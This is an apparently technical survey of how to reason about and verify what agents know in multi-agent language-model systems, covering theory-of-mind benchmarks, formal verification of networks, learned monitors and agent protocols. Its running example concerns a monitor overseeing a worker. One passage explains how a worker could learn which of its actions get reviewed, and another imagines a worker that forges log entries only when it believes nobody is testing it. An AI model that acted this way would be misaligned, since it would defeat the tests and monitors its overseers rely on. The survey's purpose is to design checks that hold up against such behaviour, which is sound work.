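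3. With these labels they trained a verifier, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to estimate whether a step is correct.
4. For a new question, a small model writes up to 1,024 solutions. The verifier scores them, and the answer whose solutions have the highest total score wins.

This raised accuracy on Hi-ToM from 47 to 81% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 75 to 85% for Qwen3 4B. On questions with four nested beliefs, accuracy rose from 37 to 75% and from 46 to 65%, respectively. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Wu and colleagues chose the best of four ways to combine the step scores for each question. On human-written stories, Qwen3 8B improved only from 85 to 89%.

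Taking the most common sampled answer did not help, however many answers were sampled. This would be expected if a model usually makes the same mistake, and it is a reason not to let copies of one model vote on what another agent knows. The verifier is also a neural network and can be wrong. A designer who already has an event model can run the product update directly, so the verifier is mainly useful when events are described only in ordinary text.

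*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RecToM, a method that turns a story into a list of events, each with the state of the world after it. To find out what Mary thinks John thinks, RecToM first builds Mary's version of the list, which includes what she could observe and keeps everything else as she last believed it to be. It then builds John's version from Mary's list rather than the true one, and takes the answer from the final state. A language model interprets the text and judges who could observe what, and an ordinary program carries out most of the updates.

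| Model | Hi-ToM, step-by-step prompt | Hi-ToM, RecToM | FanToM, step-by-step prompt | FanToM, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 99% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76% | 100% (99.5%) | 69% | 86% |

With GPT-5.4, RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question, compared with 600 for the step-by-step prompt. Its accuracy depends more on the explicit states than on the program that updates them. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points when Lei and colleagues had the language model do the updates instead, but by up to 11 points when they removed the states and kept only the events.

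FanToM consists of conversations that people join and leave. The models' remaining errors were mostly about who had heard what. For example, they treated someone who arrived late as knowing what the others had said earlier. The same difficulty arises when agents join a shared message thread halfway through. Hi-ToM includes the rules about who observes what in the task, so a perfect score there does not show that a model can work out those rules for a real system.

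RecToM can represent agents that are mistaken but not agents that are unsure, and this limitation matters for monitors. Lei and colleagues prove that the beliefs it constructs satisfy KD45, a standard set of principles for belief that replaces the truth principle of S5 with the requirement that beliefs be consistent. But each agent's version of events ends in a single state, and any fact missing from that state counts as false, so the agent has a definite belief about every fact. If the log is empty in the logging example, RecToM would represent the monitor as believing there was no violation, when in fact the monitor can't tell.

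Models may also lose track of what someone used to believe. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, generated conversations in which a speaker changes their mind, such as a customer who learns that a restaurant does not take same-day bookings. Six older models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, were good at identifying the new belief but much worse at recalling the old one, even though the whole conversation was still in their context. An agent can therefore fall short of perfect recall even when nothing has been deleted.

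### Learning to use a guess about the other player

*EpiAgent* (2026) describes a way of training a language model to use what it infers about others when it plays a game. The researchers tried it on Qwen2.5 3B in two games, bargaining over a price and a simplified form of poker. Each player has a secret persona that influences how it negotiates or bets. Before each move, the model guesses its opponent's persona, and it bases the move on that guess.

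The model plays against itself, and training alternates between improving the guesses and improving the moves. The training never reveals the true persona. A guess $\hat z$ instead earns a reward for how well it predicts what the player observes next:

$$r = \log p(\text{next observation} \mid \text{history, own move, own private information}, \hat z).$$

The model calculates this probability itself, which is reasonable in self-play because the opponent is a copy of the same model. The estimate may be poor for an opponent that reasons differently.

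In games without rule violations, the trained model earned an average of 0.092 in bargaining and 0.042 in poker. The same base model, trained to choose moves without explicit guesses, earned 0.041 and −0.026. The researchers then replaced the guesses during play, leaving the model unchanged, to test whether the guesses contributed.

| Persona supplied to the model | Bargaining, role 0 | Bargaining, role 1 | Poker, role 0 | Poker, role 1 |
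|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The model's own guess | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| The true persona | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

Better information about the opponent led to higher rewards in every column, although one of the differences is small. Only the supplied persona changed, so this is good evidence that the model's moves depend on what it assumes about the opponent. The result does not concern knowledge in the sense of $K_iK_j\varphi$, because a persona is a style of play and the method leaves out what the opponent believes about the model.

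### Pooling what the group knows

Cooperating agents have to notice what the others don't know. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to a wrong choice and the facts known to only one member each reveal the right one. The right choice is therefore distributed knowledge.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. The other two agents' private facts rule out the tunnel to East Town in the same way, which leaves North Hill.

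Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including versions of GPT-5. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. Human participants showed a smaller gap on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 39% of the time after discussion and 60% of the time when they had all the facts.

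The next experiment, on 18 tasks, separated sharing facts from reasoning about them.

| How the agents communicate | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 4% | 17% |
| Free discussion, with an extra agent that summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds in which each agent gives one or two relevant facts and an objection to the leading option, then a summary and a vote | 80% | 73% |
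| Each agent states everything it knows in the first round | 93% | 98% |

The agents failed to share their facts with each other, though they nearly always drew the right conclusion once the facts were shared. Nobody had told them that their information differed, so even a perfect reasoner could not have known which of its facts were private. But it would have known that another agent might not know a fact $p$ ($\neg K_iK_jp$), and mentioning $p$ takes little effort. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy on three tasks only from 23% to 37%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 47%. Discussion also helped less in larger groups, improving accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks were not the same.

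A designer can therefore gain more from a rule about who reports what than from a request to cooperate. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) automates such a rule. After each message, a controller measures how uncertain the agents are and how much they disagree, then selects whether an agent should challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute new evidence. Requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least. In tests with 12 models, this method was more accurate than fixed and unstructured discussions, and sometimes more accurate than agents that had all the facts from the start. Its statistical guarantee applies only to the controller's own measure of a good next step, not to whether the group's answer is right.

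Hidden-profile tasks end in a vote. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) instead studied agents that change shared files. Teams of up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 worked on sets of 20 programming subtasks, some of which depended on others. The agents received fixed assignments in one condition and divided the work themselves by exchanging messages in the other.

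The agents that organised themselves edited the same file at the same time, replaced files a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were done. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with fixed assignments. They worked at a median of 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, while teams with fixed assignments worked at 1.36 times its speed. Their one advantage was that they spent less time waiting for slow teammates.

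By Moses's principle, an agent that may start a subtask only after an earlier one is finished must know that the earlier one is finished. Fixed assignments remove much of the need for such knowledge, since an agent that owns a file doesn't need to ask who else is editing it. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not ask the agents what they thought their teammates were doing, so the results can't show whether the agents misunderstood what their teammates were doing or understood it and ignored it.

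### An experiment that would connect answers to actions

Most of this research uses puzzles and stories to measure what a model answers when asked about knowledge. In a protocol, an agent has to notice without being asked that its next action depends on what another agent knows. *Who Sees What?*, a 2025 study, gives some reason to expect models to perform differently when acting than when answering questions. Its language-model agents had to act together with a partner who could see different things. They managed simple filtering, but struggled to reason about hidden spaces and to judge when it was worth finding out more.

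A direct test would keep the facts fixed and vary only whether the knowledge condition holds. For example, the monitor reports a violation over an unreliable channel and may delete its copy of the log entry only if the coordinator knows about the violation. To follow this rule, the monitor must know that the coordinator knows, written $K_mK_cf$. The experimenter gives a language model the rule and a reason to delete the entry, such as limited storage, because a model that never deletes anything would otherwise get a perfect score. In every run, a violation has occurred and the coordinator has read the report.

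| What the monitor sees after sending its report | Is $K_mK_cf$ true? | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Keep the entry |
| An automatic receipt from the mail server, which the server sends before anyone reads the message | No | Keep the entry |
| The coordinator's own acknowledgement that it has read the report | Yes | Delete the entry |
| No acknowledgement, but a notice that the coordinator has started a replacement worker, which it does only when it knows $f$ | Yes | Delete the entry |

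Both $f$ and $K_cf$ are true in all four rows, so an agent that responds only to the facts, or only to what the coordinator knows, has no basis for treating them differently. The receipt and the replacement worker also help detect an agent that has only learned to delete the entry after any reply. A model checker can label larger sets of runs in the same way, with new wording and the roles swapped.

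The experimenter should then ask the monitor whether it can be sure that the coordinator knows, using a separate copy of each run so that the question cannot influence the action. Comparing answers with actions shows how often a model answers correctly but acts wrongly. The experimenter can also use the replacement test from *EpiAgent* by adding a note about the coordinator's knowledge to the monitor's context, correct in some runs and false in others. If the monitor's actions change to match the note, they depend on its beliefs about what the coordinator knows. If they don't, the monitor may be relying on some other cue, even if it has followed the rule in every run so far.

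## Verifying a system that contains learned agents

Any claim about what an agent knows is a claim about all possible runs of the system. A learned agent has no written protocol from which a model checker could generate those runs, so the designer has to work with a set that may be too large or too small. Which of these errors does harm depends on the condition being checked.

### Too many runs or too few

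In the logging example, let $s_4$ again be the world with a forged entry and no violation. A cautious designer might include $s_4$ even though nobody can forge entries, which gives the model too many worlds, or a careless one might omit it even though forging is possible, which leaves too few.

| Statement at $s_1$ | Forging impossible, model includes $s_4$ | Forging possible, model omits $s_4$ |
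|---|---|---|
| The monitor knows $f$ | False in the model, true in reality | True in the model, false in reality |
| The monitor does not know $f$ | True in the model, false in reality | False in the model, true in reality |

If the monitor must know $f$ before it halts the worker, the extra world only makes a good design fail the check. The missing world is worse, because the check then passes a monitor that may halt an innocent worker. If a privacy rule instead forbids the monitor to learn $f$, the extra world is the dangerous one, because the check passes even though the monitor knows $f$.

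Let $R$ be the set of actual runs, $R^+$ a set containing all of them and possibly others, and $\varphi$ a basic fact. If $K_i\varphi$ is true in $R^+$ at a point of an actual run, then $\varphi$ is true at every point of $R^+$ that agent $i$ cannot distinguish from it. Those points include all the indistinguishable points of $R$, so $K_i\varphi$ is true in $R$ too. The same steps work for nested conditions such as $K_cK_m\neg f$. Now let $R^-$ contain only some of the actual runs. If $\neg K_i\varphi$ is true at a point of $R^-$, then $R^-$ contains an indistinguishable point where $\varphi$ is false. That point belongs to an actual run, so $\neg K_i\varphi$ is true in $R$.

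A safe check of a secrecy condition such as $\Box\neg K_w(\text{sampled})$ uses both $R^-$ and $R^+$, because $\Box$ covers every run. The worker may stay ignorant in every run in $R^-$ but learn that the action was sampled in a run that $R^-$ omits, for example one where the monitor mentions its sample in a message. For every point in $R^+$, there must therefore be a point in $R^-$ where the worker has the same local state and the action is not in the sample.

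Many natural requirements mix "knows" with "does not know", sometimes without looking as if they do. Consider "the monitor halts the worker exactly when it knows $f$":

$$\Box(\text{halt} \leftrightarrow K_mf).$$

If forging is impossible but the model includes $s_4$, the monitor never knows $f$ in the model, so a monitor that never halts anyone passes, even though in reality it knows $f$ at $s_1$ and should have acted. If forging is possible but the model omits $s_4$, a monitor that halts on every entry passes, even though in reality it never knows $f$. So a single approximate model can give a false pass whether it is too large or too small.

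One remedy is to use three truth values. $K_i\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at all the indistinguishable points of $R^+$, false if $\varphi$ is false at one of those in $R^-$, and unknown otherwise. According to *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (2018), Lomuscio and colleagues published an automated three-valued method for multi-agent systems in 2016. A designer who gets "unknown" has to narrow the gap between $R^+$ and $R^-$, which for a learned agent means finding out more about what it can do.

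### Verifying the network itself

A network's weights fix how it responds to every input, so in principle a program can compute what the network would do in every run. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) defines *neural interpreted systems* to make this possible. These have local and global states, like ordinary interpreted systems, but a trained network computes part of each agent's local state from the agent's surroundings, as a vision system does from a camera image. Ordinary control logic then chooses the action.

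Their method depends on the type of network. Each unit computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $y = \max(0,x)$, which is linear on either side of zero. With a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and a number $M$ larger than any size $x$ can reach, this becomes four linear constraints:

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq x, \qquad y \leq M\delta, \qquad y \leq x + M(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta = 0$, the constraints force $y = 0$, and if $\delta = 1$, they force $y = x$. The program writes such constraints for every unit at every time step, adds the constraint that the requirement fails, and passes them all to a standard solver. If there is no solution, no run from the permitted starting states breaks the requirement. Testing could not establish this, because there can be infinitely many starting states.

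Akintunde and colleagues tried the method on two aircraft that each use a collision avoidance system made up of nine neural networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 units. They checked whether one pilot has a strategy that leaves the aircraft safely separated after a given number of one-second steps. For two of the four starting positions, they could answer this for five steps in under ten seconds using their best encoding. For the other two, they could not answer it for four steps within an hour using any version of the method.

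*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends this approach to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. A requirement can be any formula of linear temporal logic, the logic of "always", "eventually" and "until". The paper proves that no algorithm can check every such formula when the system's runs have no time limit, but its methods can check some of them.

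One method tracks only the range of each number in the system. It is fast, but it ignores how the numbers depend on each other. In their example, a network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and updates its output $z$ at each step:

$$z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ z + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)\big).$$

The first inner maximum never exceeds the second, so $z$ stays at 0. But the ranges alone, at most 1 for the first and at least 0 for the second, would allow $z$ to rise by 1 at each step and reach 3 after three steps. Because the ranges include runs that cannot happen, this method can return "true" or "unknown" but never "false". Hosseini and colleagues try it first and use the exact constraints when it fails.

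Their networks have one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units. The program took at most 12 seconds to prove that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a landing craft controlled by two layers of 32 units, checking the tenth step took seven to nine minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for the previous best method. With teams of two and four agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The proofs replace the curved equations of motion with straight pieces, so the designer must check separately that these pieces cover the real motion.

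Neither method supports knowledge operators. The logic of Akintunde and colleagues expresses what groups of agents can bring about, and the formulas of Hosseini and colleagues describe only the state of the environment. This limitation matters less for rules about actions. If a program proves that, in every run, the monitor halts the worker only if $f$ holds, then the monitor knows $f$ whenever it halts the worker. This follows from Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle, because the network's action depends only on its local state.

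To check detection within $D$ steps, a designer could again compare two copies of the system. This would double the number of constraints, and neither paper does it. Secrecy is harder to check because a leak depends on *every* matching run, and a solver that looks for a solution to one set of constraints cannot search for a leak directly.

Real-valued inputs also cause a problem if two situations are indistinguishable only when the agent's readings are exactly equal. A violation that changes a reading in the tenth decimal place is then enough for the monitor to "know" $f$, even if the network responds to both readings in the same way. The designer should round the readings to a precision the agent can use.

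Networks with a few dozen units per layer are far smaller than language models, which have billions of weights. For now, this method is an option for small controllers and perception networks.

### Letting the language model output anything

A designer can also verify a system without analysing the language model. The model of the system describes only the *controller*, the ordinary software that stores memory, calls tools and passes on messages. Wherever the language model would produce an output, the designer includes a run for every output the controller could receive. The resulting set of runs includes every actual run, however the language model behaves. If the controller has finitely many states and sorts outputs into finitely many kinds, an ordinary model checker can check the system.

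AgentVerify, a framework from 2026, treats the language model in this way and states rules about memory, tools and human approval in temporal logic, without knowledge operators. The evidence for it comes mainly from applying the rules to recordings of single runs. Such a check can show that an agent broke a rule in that run, but not what the agent knew, because knowledge depends on the other runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists AgentVerify among the 12 whose results have a high risk of bias.

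Including every output can leave agents knowing very little, and all the knowledge that this method can establish comes from the controller. Because the monitor might report a violation after reading an empty log, the coordinator knows $f$ from a report only if the controller blocks reports that have no entry behind them. Even then, the coordinator learns nothing from the absence of a report. To guarantee that the coordinator hears of every entry, the controller has to send the entries itself.

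The method is unsafe for verifying secrecy. Suppose a language-model monitor chooses which of the worker's actions to review. If the model of the system allows every choice, the worker never knows whether a given action will be reviewed, and the secrecy check passes. But the real monitor, run without random sampling and with the same instructions each time, might always choose the first action. The worker would then know that its first action will be reviewed, because this happens in every actual run.

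Stronger assumptions about the language model give the agents more knowledge but may exclude runs that actually happen. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (Khan, 2026) studies agents that share a memory. Suppose one agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a booking. If another agent changes the date to 21 June during that time, the first agent no longer knows the date when it books. Locking the record while the first agent works removes the runs in which the date changes. Khan wrote machine-checked proofs that a locking program prevents such errors, and measured its cost at up to 2.3 times that of running without locks. The framework assumes that a language model always produces the same output from the same input. Khan accepts that when outputs are sampled, the guarantees weaken and the framework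 becomes a screen that can miss problems.

### Learning a model from recorded runs

A third option is to record the agents at work and build a model of what they did. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain, a model in which each state has a fixed probability of leading to every other state.

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
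2. The agent performs the task repeatedly, and a program records the sequence of states in each run.
3. The program estimates the probability of each step from how often it occurred.
4. When the agent is in use, the program calculates how likely it is to stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

Let $n_i$ be the number of times the recorded runs left state $i$, $n_{ij}$ the number of times they went from there to state $j$, and $k_i$ the number of next states that the expert considers possible. The estimate is

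$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

Adding 1 to each count keeps rare steps in the model. If the recorded runs left a state 30 times but never moved to one of its three possible next states, that step still gets a probability of 1/33. But the algorithm builds the chain only from recorded states, so adding 1 does not bring in states that no run reached.

With enough recorded runs, the estimated chance of staying safe has a probability of at least 0.95 of being within 0.1 of the true one. Wang and colleagues calculate that this takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs for household tasks, and between 185 and 1,016 for a self-driving system. The self-driving figures hold only if they drop the added 1 and so treat every step they have not seen as impossible. They used just 30 runs per task or scenario, because they wanted to find out whether a rough model gives useful warnings.

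In seven driving scenarios, the program warned of every violation in advance at a threshold that caused no false alarms on safe runs, although in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. This is good evidence for using it as an early-warning system, but even the full guarantee would be too weak for checking a knowledge condition. An estimate within 0.1 of the truth cannot distinguish a behaviour that never happens from one that happens in 5% of runs, and a single possible counterexample makes a knowledge claim false. Wang and colleagues also point out that the guarantee does not cover a bad choice of facts. If the agent's behaviour depends on something the expert left out, more recordings will not correct the model.

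*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states. A language model sorts the actions and observations from all the runs into categories, merges categories with similar meanings, and relabels each run. An algorithm called Alergia then arranges the relabelled runs in a tree and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. Because Alergia compares continuations, it can keep separate states for situations that share a label but have different histories, which a chain with one state per label would combine. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned each model from 20 runs and give no error bound for it. They present the models as a way to understand and analyse what an agent does.

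If the language model gives forged and genuine log entries the same label, the learned model no longer contains the distinction that determines whether the monitor knows $f$. Neither ATLAS nor ProbGuard supports knowledge operators or keeps a separate record of what each agent has seen. To evaluate $K_mf$, a designer would have to add the monitor's local state to every recording.

A learned chain also adds runs. Suppose one recorded run goes from state A through B to C, and another goes from D through B to E. A chain with a single state B also contains a run from A through B to E, which may be impossible in the real system. The chain can therefore include impossible runs while missing possible ones, so neither a proof of knowledge nor a proof of ignorance carries over to the real system.

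The recordings themselves are more reliable, because every recorded run really happened. If the monitor had the same local state in two recorded runs and only one contained a violation, the monitor does not know $f$ in that state, and no further data about the same system can change this. A designer should therefore search the recordings for such pairs before building any model from them.

### What a sample can miss

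If a behaviour has probability 0.001 in each run, the probability that it is absent from 1,000 independent runs is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

| Number of recorded runs | Probability that the behaviour is absent |
|---|---|
| 20 | 98% |
| 30 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

An agent may have many rare behaviours. If it has 100, each with probability 0.001 of occurring in a given run, then on average 37 of them will not appear in 1,000 runs.

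Suppose that in one run in a thousand, the worker forges a log entry without having broken any rule. A designer who records 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no forged entry. Every entry in the recordings then accompanies a violation, so a model checker that uses only these runs reports that the monitor knows $f$ whenever it sees an entry. This result is false because the recordings omit the runs in which the worker forges an entry.

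A sample can still support a condition that allows some errors. Suppose, as before, that violations occur in 10% of runs and the log records 90% of them. Genuine entries then appear in 9% of runs and forged ones in 0.1%, so the probability of a violation given an entry is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.001} \approx 0.989.$$

A monitor that halts the worker on every entry narrowly fails a 99% rule. The 1,000 recordings are too few to show this, since they contain only about 90 entries. Even if all 90 are genuine, the designer can be 95% confident only that at least 96.7% of entries are genuine. To support the 99% rule with the same confidence, the designer would need 299 entries with no forgeries, which takes about 3,300 runs.

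These figures assume that the agents behave in use as they did in the recordings. If a worker forges entries only when it believes nobody is testing it, it will not forge any during test runs, however many there are. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the underlying logical point that sampling a neural component does not by itself satisfy a requirement that begins with "for all".

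### Changes after the check

Retraining a model, rewriting its prompt or giving it a new tool changes the set of runs. This can change what *other* agents know, even if those agents stay the same. Suppose the monitor used to report a violation only after reading a log entry, and the coordinator relied on this. After an update, the monitor sometimes reports a violation when it only suspects one. The coordinator has the same weights, prompt and messages as before, but it no longer knows $f$ when a report arrives.

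A change that only removes runs preserves established knowledge in the remaining runs, but it can reveal a secret. For example, if an update makes the monitor review every large payment, the worker knows that its large payments are under review, which it could not tell before. A change that adds runs can destroy knowledge. Few changes to a language model only add or only remove runs, so a designer cannot usually count on either knowledge or secrecy surviving an update.

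A proof about a network applies only to the weights used in the proof, so retraining means repeating the whole calculation. Recordings of the old agent may misrepresent the new one. Wang and colleagues collect their recordings before deployment and do not update the chain afterwards. In their household system, the program responds to a risk by adding a warning to the agent's prompt, so the agent then acts on a prompt that differs from those in the recordings.

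Results about a controller still hold when the language model is replaced, provided that the controller and the outputs it accepts stay the same. This is because these results already allow the model to output anything. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* similarly notes that if the rules for accepting a solution are fixed, new weights can change how often the system finds an acceptable solution, but not which tasks have one. Developers who update their agents often therefore have a strong reason to base knowledge conditions on the controller wherever possible.

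### Which conditions each method supports

Dantas and colleagues found no method for verifying language-model agents that is sound, complete and scalable and also preserves the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness. The choice of method therefore depends on the condition being checked.

| Method | "Knows" | "Does not know" | Both in one formula | After retraining or a new prompt |
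|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the network exactly | Yes, for small networks and mostly for few steps; without $K$, the designer has to restate the condition in terms of actions or pairs of runs | Sound in principle, but the solver cannot search for leaks directly | Sound in principle, but no operators for it | Repeat the proof |
| Verify the network by ranges | Yes, when the answer is "true" | No | No | Repeat the proof |
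| Let the language model output anything | Yes, if the controller guarantees enough | No | No | Still valid if the controller and its inputs are unchanged |
| Learn a Markov chain | No; it can only estimate probabilities | No | No | Record new runs |
| Compare recorded runs directly | Can refute the condition but not establish it | Can establish it for a local state that occurs in the recordings | Can settle only the parts that a matching pair of runs decides | Record new runs |

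## Writing knowledge conditions into agent protocols

The software around a language model is a good place to enforce knowledge conditions, because guarantees that come from it still hold when the model is replaced. The designer can write the conditions into the protocol, the rules for which messages agents exchange and which actions they may take. A standards body tried something similar long before language models by defining messages in terms of their senders' beliefs.

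### Messages defined by belief

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) designed a language in which programs from different makers could exchange messages. Every message has a type, such as *request* or *inform*, and FIPA (2002) made its library of types a standard. According to *CoordX Types* (2026), there are 22 types, and their definitions refer to the sender's beliefs, uncertainty and choices. An agent may send an *inform* message only if it believes the content and intends the receiver to come to believe it too.

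The first requirement works like a precondition in dynamic epistemic logic. If every agent obeyed it, a coordinator that received "inform $f$" from the monitor would know that the monitor believed $f$ when it sent the message.

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Munindar Singh objected that most applications involve independent agents of different designs, whose beliefs nobody can determine in a uniform way. Michael Wooldridge similarly argued that a standard for agents needs definitions that let someone verify compliance. Epistemic logic makes the objection precise. A monitor can send the same *inform* message whether it read a log entry or guessed. An observer who sees only messages cannot distinguish the two cases, and so never knows whether the sender complied.

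Singh's *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) proposes shifting the focus from agents' internal states to the interaction between agents. In this approach, a message creates a *commitment*, a publicly recorded obligation with a debtor, a creditor and a condition. For example, when the monitor reports a violation, it might commit itself to showing the coordinator the log entry on request. Anyone who can read the record can then check whether the monitor kept this commitment.

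Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, apply this idea to a team of agents that answers questions about industrial maintenance. The agents exchange typed operations on a shared database of faults and repairs, and a request commits the receiver to running the operation and returning the result. A language model only translates the user's question and the final answer. On 521 questions, 500 of them synthetic, the team scored 0.90 for accuracy, compared with 0.74 for agents that exchanged structured messages not grounded in the database. This gain probably came mostly from restricting agents to naming things they had retrieved, rather than from the commitments. The commitments did provide a complete audit trail.

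A commitment establishes who owes what to whom, but not that $f$ is true. A coordinator that may act only if $f$ is true still needs evidence of $f$, and it may discover a broken commitment too late.

Belief-based definitions can still guide an agent's developer, who can look inside the agent. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an extension of the agent-building platform JADE that stores beliefs and checks whether incoming and outgoing messages are consistent in form and meaning. A condition such as $K_mf$ is useful in the same way, because the monitor's designer can check it from the set of runs and the monitor's local state, even if outsiders cannot.

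Even the developer of a language-model agent may be unable to find beliefs to check. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) point out in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* that such agents have no explicit beliefs or commitments that a verifier could use. They propose that a second agent turn the first agent's statements into logical rules and look for contradictions. For example, an agent fails the check if it asserts that $p$ implies $q$ and later that $q$ implies $r$, when $r$ must not follow from $p$. This tests only consistency, so a monitor that consistently reported violations it had never seen would pass.

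### What current protocols let agents know

The two dominant protocols today are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), announced in 2025 to let agents delegate work to each other. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that both protocols specify how messages travel and how parties find each other, but do not regulate what agents say in a negotiation.

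In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same team of agents with each protocol. In A2A, an agent answers a request with either a message or a *task*, which has an identifier and a state such as "completed", "failed" or "input-required". Each agent publishes an *agent card* describing what it can do and where to reach it. MCP was simpler to use, but the researchers had to write their own code to track conversations and tasks.

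Suppose the monitor sends its report to the coordinator over A2A.

| What the monitor receives | What it can know | What it cannot tell from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It sent the report | Whether the report or the reply was lost |
| A task with an identifier | The coordinator's server received the report | Whether the language model behind the server has read it |
| The state "completed" | The server marked the task as finished | What had to happen before the server did so |
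| A signed agent card | Who signed the card | Which model and prompt produce the answers |

The third row depends on the set of runs. If the coordinator's server marks a report "completed" only after putting it into the model's context, the monitor knows from this state that the report reached the context. But A2A lets agents keep their internal workings hidden, so the two designers have to agree on such a rule separately. The server does not know whether its last reply arrived, so over an unreliable channel the server and the monitor still lack common knowledge.

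Albayaydh and Zhao report that version 1.0 of A2A introduced signed cards to prevent impersonation. According to Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, a card includes a name, a version, skills and ways to authenticate, but does not identify the underlying model. Prakash also describes A2A as stateless. This conflicts with the tasks that Predoaia and colleagues used, and Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, found that all the agent-to-agent protocols in their sample keep session state.

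Adding more fields to a message does not necessarily help. In a small test by Prakash, agents combined answers from three small models on 15 tasks. The combined results were worse when the answers came with unreliable confidence scores than when they came with none. A receiver has no way to tell a justified score of 0.84 from an unjustified one.

Albayaydh and Zhao add a program that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before delivering it. In a separate experiment, they ran an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one, although its other bids were close. A program that receives only the bids could not detect this difference and would accept both models' bids as valid, because the true value is private.

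*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) distinguishes a message's shared meaning from its delivery and format. It recommends specifying each operation's preconditions, effects and required evidence. A precondition could include a knowledge condition, provided that a program can evaluate it.

### A guard outside the model

La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that systems of language models are described in the vocabulary of multi-agent research but often lack coordination governed by a protocol and explicit social knowledge, such as a representation of what other agents know. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi et al., 2026) responds with an architecture that stores this knowledge outside the model.

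1. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "agent $a$ calls agent $b$".
2. A program called the *guard* evaluates the action's precondition against an exact record of who knows what. It does not rely on the model's summary of that record.
3. If the precondition is true, another program records the action and updates the knowledge state, and only then does the action take effect outside the system.
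4. If the precondition is false, the guard refuses and reports which condition failed.

A person can authorise a different action or change a rule, but cannot make a false precondition count as true.

In one example, agents $a$, $b$ and $c$ start with the secrets $A$, $B$ and $C$ respectively. In a call, two agents tell each other every secret they know. The precondition for a call between $a$ and $b$ is that $a$ does not yet know $B$.

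| Proposal | Secrets on record before the call | Guard's decision | Secrets on record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ calls $b$ | $a$: $A$; $b$: $B$; $c$: $C$ | Permit | $a$: $A,B$; $b$: $A,B$; $c$: $C$ |
| $a$ calls $b$ again | $a$: $A,B$; $b$: $A,B$; $c$: $C$ | Refuse, because $a$ knows $B$ | Unchanged |

The record must include what each agent heard, because a list of an agent's calls is not enough to determine what it knows. If $a$ calls $c$ at the start, $a$ learns only $C$. But if $b$ has called $c$ first, $a$ also learns $B$, even though $a$'s list contains the same single call.

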